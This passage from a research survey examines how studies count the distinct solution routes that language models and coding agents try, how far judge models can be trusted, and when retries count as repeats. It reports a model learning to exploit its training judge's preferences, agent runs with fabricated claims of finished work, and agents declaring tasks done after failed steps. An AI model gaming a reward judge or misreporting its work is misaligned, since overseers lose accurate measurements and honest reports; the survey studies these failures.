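Since rewarding surface variety had failed, the researchers tried rewarding variety as measured by a judge model. GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run throughout training, so they gave the same kind of instructions to a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B. The model being trained wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the judge grouped the correct ones. Each correct solution earned a bonus that shrank with the size n of its group, and in one version the bonus was 1/√n. Eight correct solutions would earn 2.8 in total if they were all in one group, 4 if they formed two groups of four, and 8 if each was in its own group.

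The model could raise its reward by finding new approaches or by writing solutions that the judge would split. The researchers measured the outcome with the training judge and with GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training:

| Training of the three-billion-parameter model | cov@16, training judge | cov@16, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Standard, no bonus | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
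| Smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches after training with each of the three bonuses than after standard training. For the model trained with the 1/√n bonus, GPT-5.2 counted 38% fewer approaches than for the untrained model, while the training judge counted only 18% fewer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the training judge's preferences. The best evidence is that GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the training judge in the untrained model and after standard training, but fewer after every version of the bonus. A general loss of variety should have lowered both counts without reversing their order. However, the bonus was a weak incentive even by the training judge's count, which only the smoothed version clearly raised above its level after standard training. The experiment also covers only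 one small model.

The models trained with a bonus solved slightly more olympiad problems than the model with standard training. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the training judge's count would have missed most of the decline.

A judge may agree with people on ordinary solutions and still miscount distinct routes once a model is trained to raise the count. Developers who use the count as a training target need a separate judge, and preferably some fresh human labels, to measure the result. Choosing between prompts or models by their route counts carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

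### Human checks on agents' logs

Studies of agents differ widely in how they check their judges. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label each turn of software repair runs as locating the bug, reproducing it, fixing it, verifying the fix or doing other work. For command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 gave each tool call one of ten action types. Three people independently labelled 200 runs using the same lists, and they agreed with GPT-5.5 on about 94% of 15,610 labels, with a kappa of 0.93.

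Each run had only one human annotator, so nobody knows how often people would have agreed with each other. On command-line actions, the judge agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with another 97% of the time. The annotators may have read the labels differently, or one may have had harder runs.

These labels are also easier to apply than route labels. The log usually shows whether a command edited a source file, but it may not show whether the edit follows a new idea for the fix. A judge that is 94% reliable at identifying the stage of the work could be much less reliable at deciding whether A's move to a mirror is a new route.

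A judge may also depart from the rubric's exact wording. Under the rubric, an edit counted as a fix only if it resolved the bug, so failed runs should have had no fixes, yet GPT-5.5 labelled fixes in many of them. That reading was sensible, because the literal one would have left every failed attempt unlabelled. Researchers who count failed routes should use a rubric that doesn't define an attempt by its success.

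In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,794 runs of command-line agents, with evidence for each label. Two annotators then reviewed every failed run in full and decided the final labels, which included the step with the decisive error and what the agent mostly did after it could no longer recover. Kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels.

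Starting from a judge's draft makes it feasible to label more than 63,000 steps, and people can correct the draft where the judge has misread the code. But both annotators worked from a draft. If it is plausible but wrong, they may both accept it, and their shared error will be counted as agreement in kappa. Researchers could measure this effect by having other annotators label some of the runs without a draft.

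*Agent-Diff* describes no comparison of its judge's labels with human labels. The judge was also one of the nine models in the benchmark, so it labelled its own runs as well as other models' runs. For both reasons, the share of runs it assigned to each recovery strategy is weaker evidence than the labels in the other two studies.

### What an agent says and what it does

An agent's log contains both the agent's work and its account of that work, and the two may differ. Judges rarely face this difficulty with mathematical solutions. In one *Agent-Diff* run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in a file storage service and add eight files to it. It used the wrong part of the service, got back empty values, and found that the only existing collection was "Favorites". It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result.

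Such claims are common enough to distort a count. The judge in *Agent-Diff* found some kind of fabrication in 37% of runs. Its rubric has separate codes for claiming an action that isn't in the log, falsely claiming to have finished, and reasoning that contradicts the next action. A judge that counts routes needs similar checks to exclude routes the agent only claims to have tried.

An announcement can also mislead a judge about an action that did take place, just as it can mislead a researcher who groups attempts by stated plan. If A moves to a mirror without announcing it, the judge may miss the change. Error messages won't always show that the agent's account is wrong. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled, half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7, but half of the runs showed no outward sign of failure until about step 16.

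Overall agreement rates don't show how often a judge makes this mistake. Researchers could measure it with a version of the paraphrase test that keeps the commands and results, rewrites only the agent's announcements, and checks whether the judge's labels change. They could also remove the agent's reasoning, but then the judge may have trouble working out what a long script is for. A compromise is to have the judge name the server or data source that each attempt depends on and quote the command that shows it.

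### When people disagree

A judge that agrees with people applies a definition much as they do, but the definition may still not suit the researcher's purpose. Annotators could all agree that curl and wget are different tools, and a judge could match their labels every time, but the resulting count would still credit A with a new route for trying a second tool on a dead server.

When annotators disagree about a pair, there may be no correct answer for the judge to find. In Lee and colleagues' study, the researchers decided the final labels for the 16 disputed pairs, so a judge's score on those pairs measures how well it predicts the researchers' decisions. The disputed pairs still shouldn't be dropped, because a log may contain many borderline cases, and the count of distinct routes depends on how the judge treats them.

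It is more informative to report the judge's accuracy separately for clear and disputed pairs, and to count the routes twice, once with doubtful cases merged and once with them split. If B still has more routes than A in both counts, the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison. If the order changes, the log alone isn't enough to determine which agent took more routes under that definition.

When agents use tools, researchers can sometimes test whether two attempts differ instead of relying on opinion. For example, to find out whether both attempts depend on the same server, they can rerun them in a copy of the environment with that server switched off. If either attempt still works, they don't both depend on it, even if the annotators or the judge decided that they did.

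## Can the possible routes be listed in advance?

Instead of sorting attempts into routes after a run, researchers can list the possible routes first and check which ones the agent used. This makes agents easier to compare, because they all face the same list. It also puts a count in proportion, since finding two routes out of two is a different result from finding two out of ten. The usual score is

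coverage = |F ∩ R| / |R|

where R is the reference list, F is the set of routes the agent found, and the bars mean "the number of routes in". A route that isn't on the list adds nothing to coverage, so the score is only as good as the list.

### Tasks with a complete list

In some artificial tasks, a program can work out every valid answer. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) asks models for all the distinct orderings of a list that may contain duplicates. The list 1, 1, 2 has three: 112, 121 and 211. A model's score is the share of the distinct orderings it reaches. *HypoSpace* (2025) uses puzzles such as finding every causal diagram that fits a set of observations. It separately scores how many of a model's answers are valid, how many are not repeats, and how much of the full set the model recovers.

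These lists are complete, but they list answers rather than routes, and a model could produce all three orderings by one method. Someone also has to decide which answers are equivalent. *HypoSpace* converts equivalent answers to a standard form before comparing them, which requires the same kind of choice as canonicalising tool calls.

Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, apply a similar idea to real data. They chose tasks from five domains for which a program can check whether an output is useful and whether it differs from the others in a way that matters for the task. They counted the distinct useful outputs in a fixed number of attempts. Simple measures of how much the outputs varied did not reliably predict this count.

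Few agent tasks allow such checks. For example, nobody can list every way to get a file onto a computer. A researcher can instead build a small environment where only certain routes work, or collect routes from people or successful runs.

### A game with four paths to each goal

MUTATE, the text game by Park and colleagues, is a small world of this kind. It has ten scenarios in which an agent moves between places, collects objects, and uses or combines them. Six scenarios have one phase, and four have two phases separated by a checkpoint. Each phase has four paths, which the designers meant to differ in mechanism. One path uses an object's ordinary physical properties, one uses a different physical or chemical principle, and two are indirect, such as working out a code. To deal with a beehive, for example, the agent can:

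- put on protective clothing and remove the nest
- calm the bees with smoke from burning newspaper
- restore the phone number on a flyer and call experts
- use flowers to lure the bees to a tree in the garden

The prompt for later trials blocks a path that the agent has already used by naming the action that finished the game and forbidding the agent to finish that way again. A trial ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of steps or repeats meaningless actions for 20 steps in a row. With four trials per scenario and four paths per phase, an agent needs a new path in every trial to get full marks.

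The 14 phases should have 56 paths, and Park and colleagues divide by 56. But their catalogue lists only 55, so the highest possible score is 55 out of 56.

| | Paths found, out of 56 | Average steps | Originality of unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27 (48.2%) | 26.3 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 with EscapeAgent | 35 (62.5%) | 44.9 | 2.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 (53.6%) | 26.9 | 2.76 |
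| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with EscapeAgent | 37 (66.1%) | 43.9 | 2.53 |
| Human average | 44.75 (79.9%) | 34.3 | not scored |

The difference between the two models is small. When Park and colleagues ran the game three more times with random sampling, Claude averaged 50% and GPT-5.4 averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points for GPT-5.4.

The gap between models and people is larger. The human average comes from four graduate students who played under the same blocking rule but could remember earlier parts of a trial, while an agent's working memory held only its last ten steps. This difference probably explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.4 found 33 paths instead of 27 when it also had a record of failed actions, grouped by the object it had tried them on.

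### Swapping tools within a blocked mechanism

Park and colleagues call the habit of swapping tools within a blocked mechanism "mechanism shift failure". In a laundry scenario, Claude faced a rusty gate, and the prompt forbade loosening it with detergent, a method that had already worked. Claude considered a metal pipe, a coin and a rolling basket, and then tried to put detergent on the pipe. These were all ways to lubricate or lever the same gate. Claude never found the two remaining paths, moving a machine with a dolly and working out a passcode.

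This is much like agent A's switch from curl to wget on the dead host. Park and colleagues illustrate the pattern with excerpts but don't say how often it happened.

EscapeAgent, an earlier method, keeps a list of unsolved tasks and suggests uses for each new tool. Park and colleagues tested it on four models. All four found more paths with it, but they also took more steps, and their unsuccessful attempts were rated less original. Park and colleagues conclude that the agents searched more widely within mechanisms they had already considered. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the higher path count, because each listed path in a phase is supposed to have its own mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the agents tried many more things, some of which worked and some of which were pointless, such as applying money to unrelated shelves.

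The originality ratings are also weak evidence, because the judge's ratings correlated at only 0.41 with human ratings. The rise in steps is clearer and is a good reason to report coverage together with the effort it took.

### What blocking can and can't show

Without blocking, an agent that always starts with its best idea might take the same path in all four trials, even if it knew all four paths.

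But blocking enforces the designers' division of solutions into paths without showing that it is correct. On a sinking ship, an agent can reach the deck through a locked door, a maintenance hatch, a duct or a service lift. The game counts these as four paths, although someone could reasonably say that the hatch, the duct and the lift are all the same idea, finding another way up. In another scenario, sealing a hose with gum and sealing it with tape count as one path. If the designers had merged the hatch and the duct, the game would have blocked both after an agent used either. The scores would have changed, but the results would not have shown which division was better.

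The game also rejects actions that would work in a real room if its designers didn't write them into the scenario. Unsuccessful attempts don't count towards coverage. They go into the separate ratings, which don't record which path an attempt belonged to. In a zombie scenario, Qwen3-235B tried to use smell as a disguise, one of the listed paths, but it mixed an infected rag with solvent instead of making something wearable, so the attempt added nothing to its coverage.

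Blocking a route would be harder with real tools. If a prompt forbade agent A from running curl on the host, A could still get the file by the same route using wget, as long as the host was working. To block the route, the researcher would have to take the host offline.

### Lists collected from people

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 80 competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for mathematics enthusiasts. They grouped the solutions to each problem by the decisive step in the reasoning, which gave a list of 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. Two pairs of coders checked the method on 30 problems and agreed on 93% of their decisions.

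One problem is to count the towers eight cubes high that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. The first listed strategy is to count the arrangements of all nine cubes, since removing the last cube from each gives every tower exactly once. The second is to add the number of towers for each colour of unused cube (280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260).

Yang and colleagues asked four models to solve each problem in several distinct ways. Two language models then matched the solutions to the list, and people settled the cases where those two models disagreed.

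| Model | Listed strategies found, out of 217 | Valid strategies outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (69%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 130 (60%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128 (59%) | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 (46%) | 10 |
| All four together | 175 (81%) | 50 |

A valid strategy outside the list counts separately as new. This is fairer than MUTATE's treatment, but someone still has to decide what is new. For the cubes, GPT-5.4 counted all possible colourings and subtracted those that used too many cubes of one colour. The coders matched this to the three-case strategy. On a problem about coin tosses, they counted a solution that fills in a table of results step by step as new, although the list already had several ways of counting the same sequences. Both decisions are defensible, but other coders might have disagreed. Even when the two language models agreed on a strategy, human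 coders agreed with them on only 85% of a sample. A list therefore doesn't remove the need for a judge, although matching a solution to a description is probably easier than sorting a whole set from scratch.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the human reference set. That set pools the work of a whole community, so the result doesn't mean that a model knows fewer strategies than one person. Together, the four models found 225 valid strategies, which is more than the reference set contains. A model can also find more strategies than it gives in a single response. On 20 problems with 55 reference strategies, GPT-5.4 found 28 in its first run and 34 after a second. Further runs helped less, and the best model had found only 39 after three.

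Yang and colleagues refined a few strategies on the list after seeing the models' solutions, so it was not completely fixed in advance. This probably made the list more accurate, but it also means that the list partly depends on the models being scored.

Only valid solutions count towards the totals, but the coders could still label some failed ones, such as a solution by Claude that followed a listed strategy but contradicted itself. Similarly, a researcher studying agents could match A's first eight attempts to the route "download the file from a server", even though none of them succeeded, and record separately which routes worked.

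*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) also uses human solutions, usually three to five per problem, from textbooks, contest notes and websites. It scores a model by the share of these methods it finds in a given number of attempts. On 16 of 20 problems, a model trained to favour rare strategies found the same share as the original model, and on the other four it found more. The score doesn't count valid methods that aren't among the human solutions, so it would miss any that the training produced.

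### Lists built from successful runs

People seldom write down several ways to fix the same software bug, so *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) built its references from agents' successful runs. It used 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 software tasks, and for each task it merged five runs that had passed the tests into a graph. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, which branches where they diverge. Two searches for similar text can count as equivalent even if they use different programs. Each path from start to finish is an accepted way to do the task. A run is never part of the graph used to score it.

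The quality score depends partly on how many of the graph's steps a run matches, and partly on whether the agent moves sensibly from exploring the code to editing and testing it. A valid run outside the accepted paths therefore loses points for the steps it doesn't match, but can make up for some of them by being orderly. About 53% of passing runs were coherent but overlapped little with the graph, and most of these received a middling score.

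Sahoo and colleagues classified 122 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent got a correct result through a poor process, but 15 of these runs had taken a legitimate alternative approach. In one of the 15, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, yet it matched only 11% of the reference and scored 37 out of 100.

When half of all successful runs overlap so little with five other successes, the graph is probably missing some routes. It may also be splitting single routes into several branches, because each branch is a sequence of steps and two agents can read different files and reach the same fix. Each branch also includes the detours of the run it came from. If B got its file by asking the user, its failed disk search and rebuild would become part of an accepted path.

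Failed runs never enter the graph, so a route that has never succeeded can't be on the list. Sahoo and colleagues still scored the failed runs and labelled 55% of them "Partial-fail", meaning that they stayed fairly close to a known successful process. This could help a developer find runs that nearly worked, but it doesn't measure variety. An agent that tries three original ideas without success may score lower than one that follows a familiar path and makes a mistake at the end.

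The choice of runs also matters. In a test on one task, that choice explained 64% of the variation in how well the scores separated passing runs from failing ones, and the order of merging explained the rest. When Sahoo and colleagues scored each model against graphs that excluded its own runs, seven of the eight models scored lower, by up to 3.8 points. A model therefore has a small advantage when its own runs help to define the list.

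A list of routes drawn from one model can miss routes that a closely related model uses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained version used fewer routes per question (2.66, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses followed a route that the base model hadn't used on the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to be searched.

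One remedy is to check whether an unlisted route is valid before penalising it. The judge in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) looks for defects such as a missing prerequisite, and is instructed not to treat a departure from the reference plan as an error in itself. Gemini 3 Pro's judgements matched people's on 92.6% of 54 valid plans that differed from the reference. This check helps avoid rejecting good plans, but the researcher still has to decide whether a valid plan is a new route or a variant of a listed one.

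### How many routes were available?

If we count downloading from a server and installing a package as different mechanisms, agent A used two. If the machine had no other copy of the file, no raw logs and no user to ask, A may have tried everything it could. If all of B's options were also open to A, at least five mechanisms were available: downloading, installing a package, searching the disk, rebuilding the file and asking the user. A used two of these and B used four. A's count of two suggests that it was stuck in the second case, but not in the first.

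This list of five comes from just two logs, so it may be too short. If a third agent recovered the file from a backup, A's coverage would fall from 40% to 33% and B's from 80% to 67%, although neither had done anything differently.

Even when the list of routes is complete, the number of routes affects scores. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) uses logic puzzles from which the researchers removed clues until each had exactly two, three or four solutions. It measures breadth as the effective number of solutions a model gives, which gives less weight to rare ones, divided by the total number of solutions. A model that always gives the same solution scores 50% on a puzzle with two solutions and 25% on a puzzle with four. Its average score can therefore change with the choice of puzzles, even if its behaviour doesn't.

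If a model is equally likely to produce either of two solutions, the more common one in 32 attempts will make up about 57% of its answers on average. A 57–43 split is therefore no evidence that the model is more likely to produce one than the other.

For agents, "available" could mean that a route would have worked or that it was worth trying. If the disk held no cached copy, B's search could not have succeeded, but B could not have known that beforehand. If the list included only working routes, it would omit the search, and B would get no credit for a sensible change of approach. Such a list works for measuring how many solutions a model can produce. To measure adaptation after failure, the list should also include routes that were reasonable to try given what the agent knew at the time.

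The agent also needs enough chances to try different routes. An agent that succeeds on its first attempt has no reason to try a second route, and one limited to three attempts can't try five. A low count of routes is informative only if the agent had other routes worth trying, needed another one, and had enough attempts left to try it.

A researcher who designs the test can build in a known set of routes. For example, the researcher could provide four ways to obtain a file, confirm that each one works, and then disable them one at a time. Agents may still find a fifth, so someone should read the trajectory of every success that matches no listed route, add any new route to the list, and rescore all the agents.

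## When is a new-looking attempt a repeat of a failed one?

An attempt repeats a failed one if it still depends on the assumption that made the earlier attempt fail. For example, if a curl download fails because the server is down, trying wget on the same server is a repeat, even though the command is different. Singh and colleagues can apply this test directly because they are the ones who break the assumptions.

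### Breaking a known assumption

Their method, AGNI, starts with command-line tasks and uses GPT-5.5 at every stage:

1. GPT-5.5 tries each task eight times, and the researchers drop any task it never solves.
2. It reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them, such as that a directory is writable.
3. It proposes changes to the environment that would each make one assumption false.
4. It implements a change and writes a reference solution that copes with it.
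5. It tries the changed task eight times.

The researchers keep a changed task only if the new reference solution works, the original one fails and at least one of the eight new runs succeeds. GPT-5.5 also reads those runs to check that every successful one handled the change and that none of them cheated. The agents under test then get the original instructions, so they have to discover the change themselves.

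In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Successful runs used nohup, a program that keeps a command running after the terminal closes. In the changed environment, a script blocks nohup from launching the server, but the server still starts without it. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle and left it out. In another, the same model kept trying launch commands that all used nohup and never got the server running.

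The researchers kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solved it at least once, which probably gives GPT-5.5 an advantage over the other six models in the tests.

### Labelling the steps

GPT-5.5 also judged the runs. It gave each step one or more labels for its purpose, and six of them are useful for telling routes apart:

- **Execute:** make the first real attempt at the task
- **Diagnose:** look for the cause of a visible failure
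- **Explore:** look for another method without using it yet
- **Retry:** repeat a failed strategy, or a superficial variant that keeps the failed assumption
- **Revise:** apply a changed method that addresses the failed assumption
- **Repair:** finish the required output once the obstacle is out of the way

The remaining labels cover inspecting the task's files, verifying results, declaring the task finished, cheating and anything else. The judge also marked when the agent reached each of five stages: observed (evidence of the change appeared), recognised (the agent treated it as unexpected), diagnosed (the agent identified the cause), revised (the agent got past the obstacle) and solved (the agent completed the task).

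In the read-only directory example, a successful run wrote its output to a directory that is no longer writable. The table shows an invented run on the changed task, labeled according to the judge's instructions.

| Step | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the input files | inspect | |
| 2. Writes the output with a shell command and gets a "read-only" error | execute | observed |
| 3. Tries to write to the same directory with Python | retry | |
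| 4. Calls the error unexpected, checks the directory's settings and finds the cause | diagnose | recognised, diagnosed |
| 5. Restores write access | revise | revised |
| 6. Runs the shell command from step 2 again, and it works | repair | solved |

Exact matching would wrongly treat step 3 as new because its command is different, and step 6 as a repeat because its command is the same. Step 3 still depends on the directory being writable, while step 6 comes after the agent has made it writable.

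A step gets the "revise" label for its purpose, even if it fails, but an agent reaches the "revised" stage only if its new method gets past the obstacle. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 in revising their strategies refers to the stage, so it leaves out new approaches that didn't work. The label is better for counting routes because it includes the ones that failed.

### How often do models retry?

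The table shows how the seven models behaved on the changed versions of 140 tasks, with five runs per task. The third column gives the chance that the step after a retry is another retry. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent declared the task finished straight after a step that failed or only partly worked.

| Model | Runs with a retry | Chance of another retry | Runs that stopped after a failed or partial step |
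|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% | 12% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% | 21% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 35% | 31% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 16% |

GPT-5.4-mini retried in fewer runs than Kimi-2.6, but was far more likely to keep retrying once it had started. If the chance p of another retry is the same at every step, a series of retries lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average. That is 2.0 steps for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.8 for Grok-4.20, and 1.1 for both Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.5. A single retry may be a quick check that the failure was real, so a long series is better evidence that an agent is stuck.

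Some models may again have low retry rates because they give up. Mistral-Large-3 retried less often than Grok-4.20 but stopped after an unsuccessful step almost twice as often.

Singh and colleagues gave the judge a description of the change, which should make these labels more reliable than labels for an ordinary log. They also gave it the grader's result and told it not to infer the earlier stages from that result, but they don't describe comparing its labels with human ones.

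### Does it help to diagnose the failure?

Agents succeeded more often when they identified the cause before changing strategy than when they changed strategy without a diagnosis. The success rates were 96% versus 68% for GPT-5.5, and 64% versus 20% for Grok-4.20. The same pattern held for all seven models.

This is a correlation, because nobody assigned some runs to diagnose the fault and others not to. A fault with a clear error message is easier to diagnose and probably also easier to fix. The judge may also have been more likely to credit an agent with a diagnosis if it could see that the run had passed. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% of its runs, so its 68% figure is based on at most about a fifth of them.

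Another experiment gives better evidence that knowing the cause helps. Telling agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it, recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average (59.2% to 82.1% for individual models). However, an agent that knows about a change from the start can plan around it, whereas one that discovers it partway through must abandon a plan it has already begun.

Some agents also retried after finding the cause. Mistral-Large-3 retried immediately after 17% of its diagnoses, compared with 5% for GPT-5.5.

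### Rewarding new fixes

Agents may get stuck because they repeat failed strategies. Singh and colleagues tested whether rewarding an agent for trying something new would help, using Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They first trained a version that had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, and rewarded it only for completing the task. This version solved 37.9% of changed tasks.

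They then trained another version with an additional reward:

- a bonus of 0.1 for each of up to two distinct new fixes after a failure, if the model had labelled a command "diagnose" or "revise"
- a penalty of 0.05 if any command failed
- a penalty of 0.05 for each of up to three repeats of a command with no change to the environment in between

Completing the task was worth 1, and failed runs got only a quarter of any bonus. Missing labels carried a small penalty.

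The new version did more of what the reward encouraged. By its own labels, it followed 88.2% of failures with a diagnosis or revision within two commands, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. Success fell to 25.1% on changed tasks and from 64.3% to 53.9% on the original tasks.

One reason may be that the reward depended on the model's labels and the pattern of its commands, so a fix could earn the bonus without addressing the fault. The bonus was also available only after a failure, so a run that passed without a failed command earned 1, while one that passed after one failure and two new fixes earned 1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15.

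This incentive can't fully explain the drop in success. A third version kept the same bonus and penalties but added rewards for checking the result and finishing the task, and it solved 38.8% of changed tasks. The results show that rewarding new fixes can do harm, but not that it always does. Lee and colleagues had a similar result, in which models learned to satisfy the training judge instead of finding more approaches.

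### Rules for what is not a new strategy

Outside such experiments, a judge has to work out which assumption failed and whether the next attempt still relies on it. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, wrote explicit rules for this. Their system looks for the step that caused a run to fail, and the rules cover cases in which a website or tool misbehaves:

- Clicking back, reloading the same broken page, or retrying the same address, query or tool is not a change of strategy.
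- If the same source causes trouble again, an earlier fix no longer counts.
- In a genuine change of strategy, the agent explicitly recognises the problem and its next action takes a different path.

Under these rules, agent A doesn't change strategy in attempts 2 to 5, because they all use the same address. Its move to a mirror takes a different path, but would count as a change of strategy only if A had said that something was wrong with the original host. That condition makes sense for judging whether an agent understood a fault, but it should be dropped for counting routes, because a download from a mirror doesn't depend on the original host, whether or not A mentions it.

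The definition in Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, fits better. An agent adapts meaningfully if it does at least one of the following:

- changes its working hypothesis
- resolves a prerequisite
- gathers evidence that can distinguish between explanations
- changes what the attempt depends on
- adopts a substantively different strategy

An attempt repeats a failed one if it keeps the same failed assumption, even if it changes the syntax, wrapper, tool, protocol or hostname. Switching to a mirror, for example, drops the failed assumption if only the original host is down, but keeps it if the machine has no network connection.

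Whether a change is superficial depends on the fault, so a fixed list of superficial changes won't work either. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a stray character in the first line of a script prevents it from starting directly. GPT-5.4-mini solved the task by running the same script through bash. This changed only how the script was launched, but it avoided the broken line. If the fault had been in the body of the script, the same change would have been a retry.

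A failed assumption can also lie several steps back. In a run that Qi and colleagues describe, a customer-service agent tried to upgrade only one of two flights to business class, although the airline's rules required the same class for the whole reservation. The system charged for both flights, and the total exceeded the balance on the customer's gift card. The agent then tried another gift card, a certificate and a payment split between several methods. All four payment attempts were for an upgrade that the rules did not allow. A judge that checked only whether the payment method had changed would count each attempt as new.

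*STT-Arena* (2026), which tests agents in environments that change during a task, reports that they often misread failures. Some mistook a policy lockout for an incorrect parameter. An agent that makes this mistake may try one parameter after another, and each call will look new even though the policy blocks them all.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) defines a switch as a call to a different tool after a failure. With one of the three agent frameworks in the study, agents switched after 68% of failed calls. Some of those switches may have relied on the same assumption as the failed call, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents changed route.

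People also find it hard to decide whether an agent has dealt with an error. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs and decide whether the agent later repaired each one, kept relying on it, or never used the mistaken information again. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.54 for finding errors and only 0.38 for deciding what became of them. A judge has to make a similar decision when it checks whether a new attempt still relies on a failed assumption, though the annotators in this study were not labeling retries.

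### Many versions of one idea

In some long tasks, attempts seldom fail outright. For example, an agent trying to improve a prediction model gets a score for every version and can spend hours on small changes that don't raise it. If the goal is a better score, a small change that follows an unsuccessful one is a minor variant of a failed attempt, even though the code runs without errors.

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on seven Kaggle machine-learning competitions. One agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini. In a representative run, Codex saved 1,290 graded submissions, but merging neighbouring submissions with identical code left only 16 versions.

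Those 16 could still be variants of one idea. Competitors often build an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. They can add another model or change how much weight each one gets. In 78% of its ensemble edits, Codex only changed the weights in a set of models to which it never added another. Among people, adding or changing a model raised by 6.4 percentage points the chance that the next version would improve, while changing only the weights lowered that chance by 5.8 points. For Codex, neither kind of edit made a difference.

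The researchers also counted pivots, which they defined as edits to the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted in 25% of edits and Codex in 9%. Pooling all of Codex's edits lowers its figure to 2.8%, because a single run supplied more than half of those edits.

MLEvolve, an agent that explores several branches of a solution at once, pivoted in 58% of its edits but gained little from doing so. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three versions after a pivot as +1 if it improved and −1 if it got worse. The average was +0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve. An agent can therefore drop one idea after another without making progress, and counting routes alone would make MLEvolve look better than Codex.

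These differences reflect more than ability. The agents had twelve hours, while people could work for weeks, and the public records contain only the versions that people chose to save. The labels also came from language models.

*TEC* (2026) found a similar contrast in web searches. After a wrong answer, people's queries moved further from the meaning of the original question, while models mostly changed the wording. People recovered from errors 74.5% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, 50.0%. GPT-4o-mini is now old, so the gap may be smaller for current agents.

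### When repeating is sensible

A judge can also err by treating every repeat as a failure to adapt. Qi and colleagues' instructions avoid this because repeating an action that has already gone wrong counts as endless retrying only if neither the environment nor the strategy has changed in a relevant way.

Singh and colleagues rewarded justified repeats in one of their training experiments. The model earned a bonus if a command that had failed succeeded later, after a step labelled "diagnose" or "revise". Success on changed tasks was 38.0% with the bonus and 37.9% without it. The reward also included a bonus for checking the result, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding repeats.

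In another task, an environment setting adds a folder name to every file in an archive, and the agent has to create an archive without it. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini identified the setting as a possible cause, cleared it and created the archive again, this time correctly. In a second run, it repeated the archive command without clearing the setting and got the same wrong names. A judge that looked only at the archive command could miss the difference.

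*When Tools Fail* (2026) tests how agents handle temporary and permanent tool faults, some of which produce an error message while others silently return wrong data. Repeating a call helps only if the fault is temporary, but the first response may not show whether it is.

An agent that never repeats a call can do badly. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents have to work out what their tools do, and some calls time out because of temporary faults. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated the call after 71.8% of timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B never did. When models didn't retry, they abandoned correct ideas about the tools and had to search again. Deciding whether to retry was harder when the tools' functions could also change during the task, because a failure might then mean that an idea was no longer correct. GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of timed-out calls without this and other complications,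 and 43.6% with them.

A repeat may also have side effects. A payment request that times out may already have gone through, so sending it again could charge the customer twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a repeat as justified if there is proof that the first call never ran or if the service guarantees that it will recognise a duplicate. A service can recognise duplicates by an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when the agent resends the request. Repeating a download is usually harmless, so A didn't need such a guarantee.

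Some repeats come from the agent's framework rather than the agent's own decision. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong. Researchers comparing agents should check for such features before attributing retries to the model.

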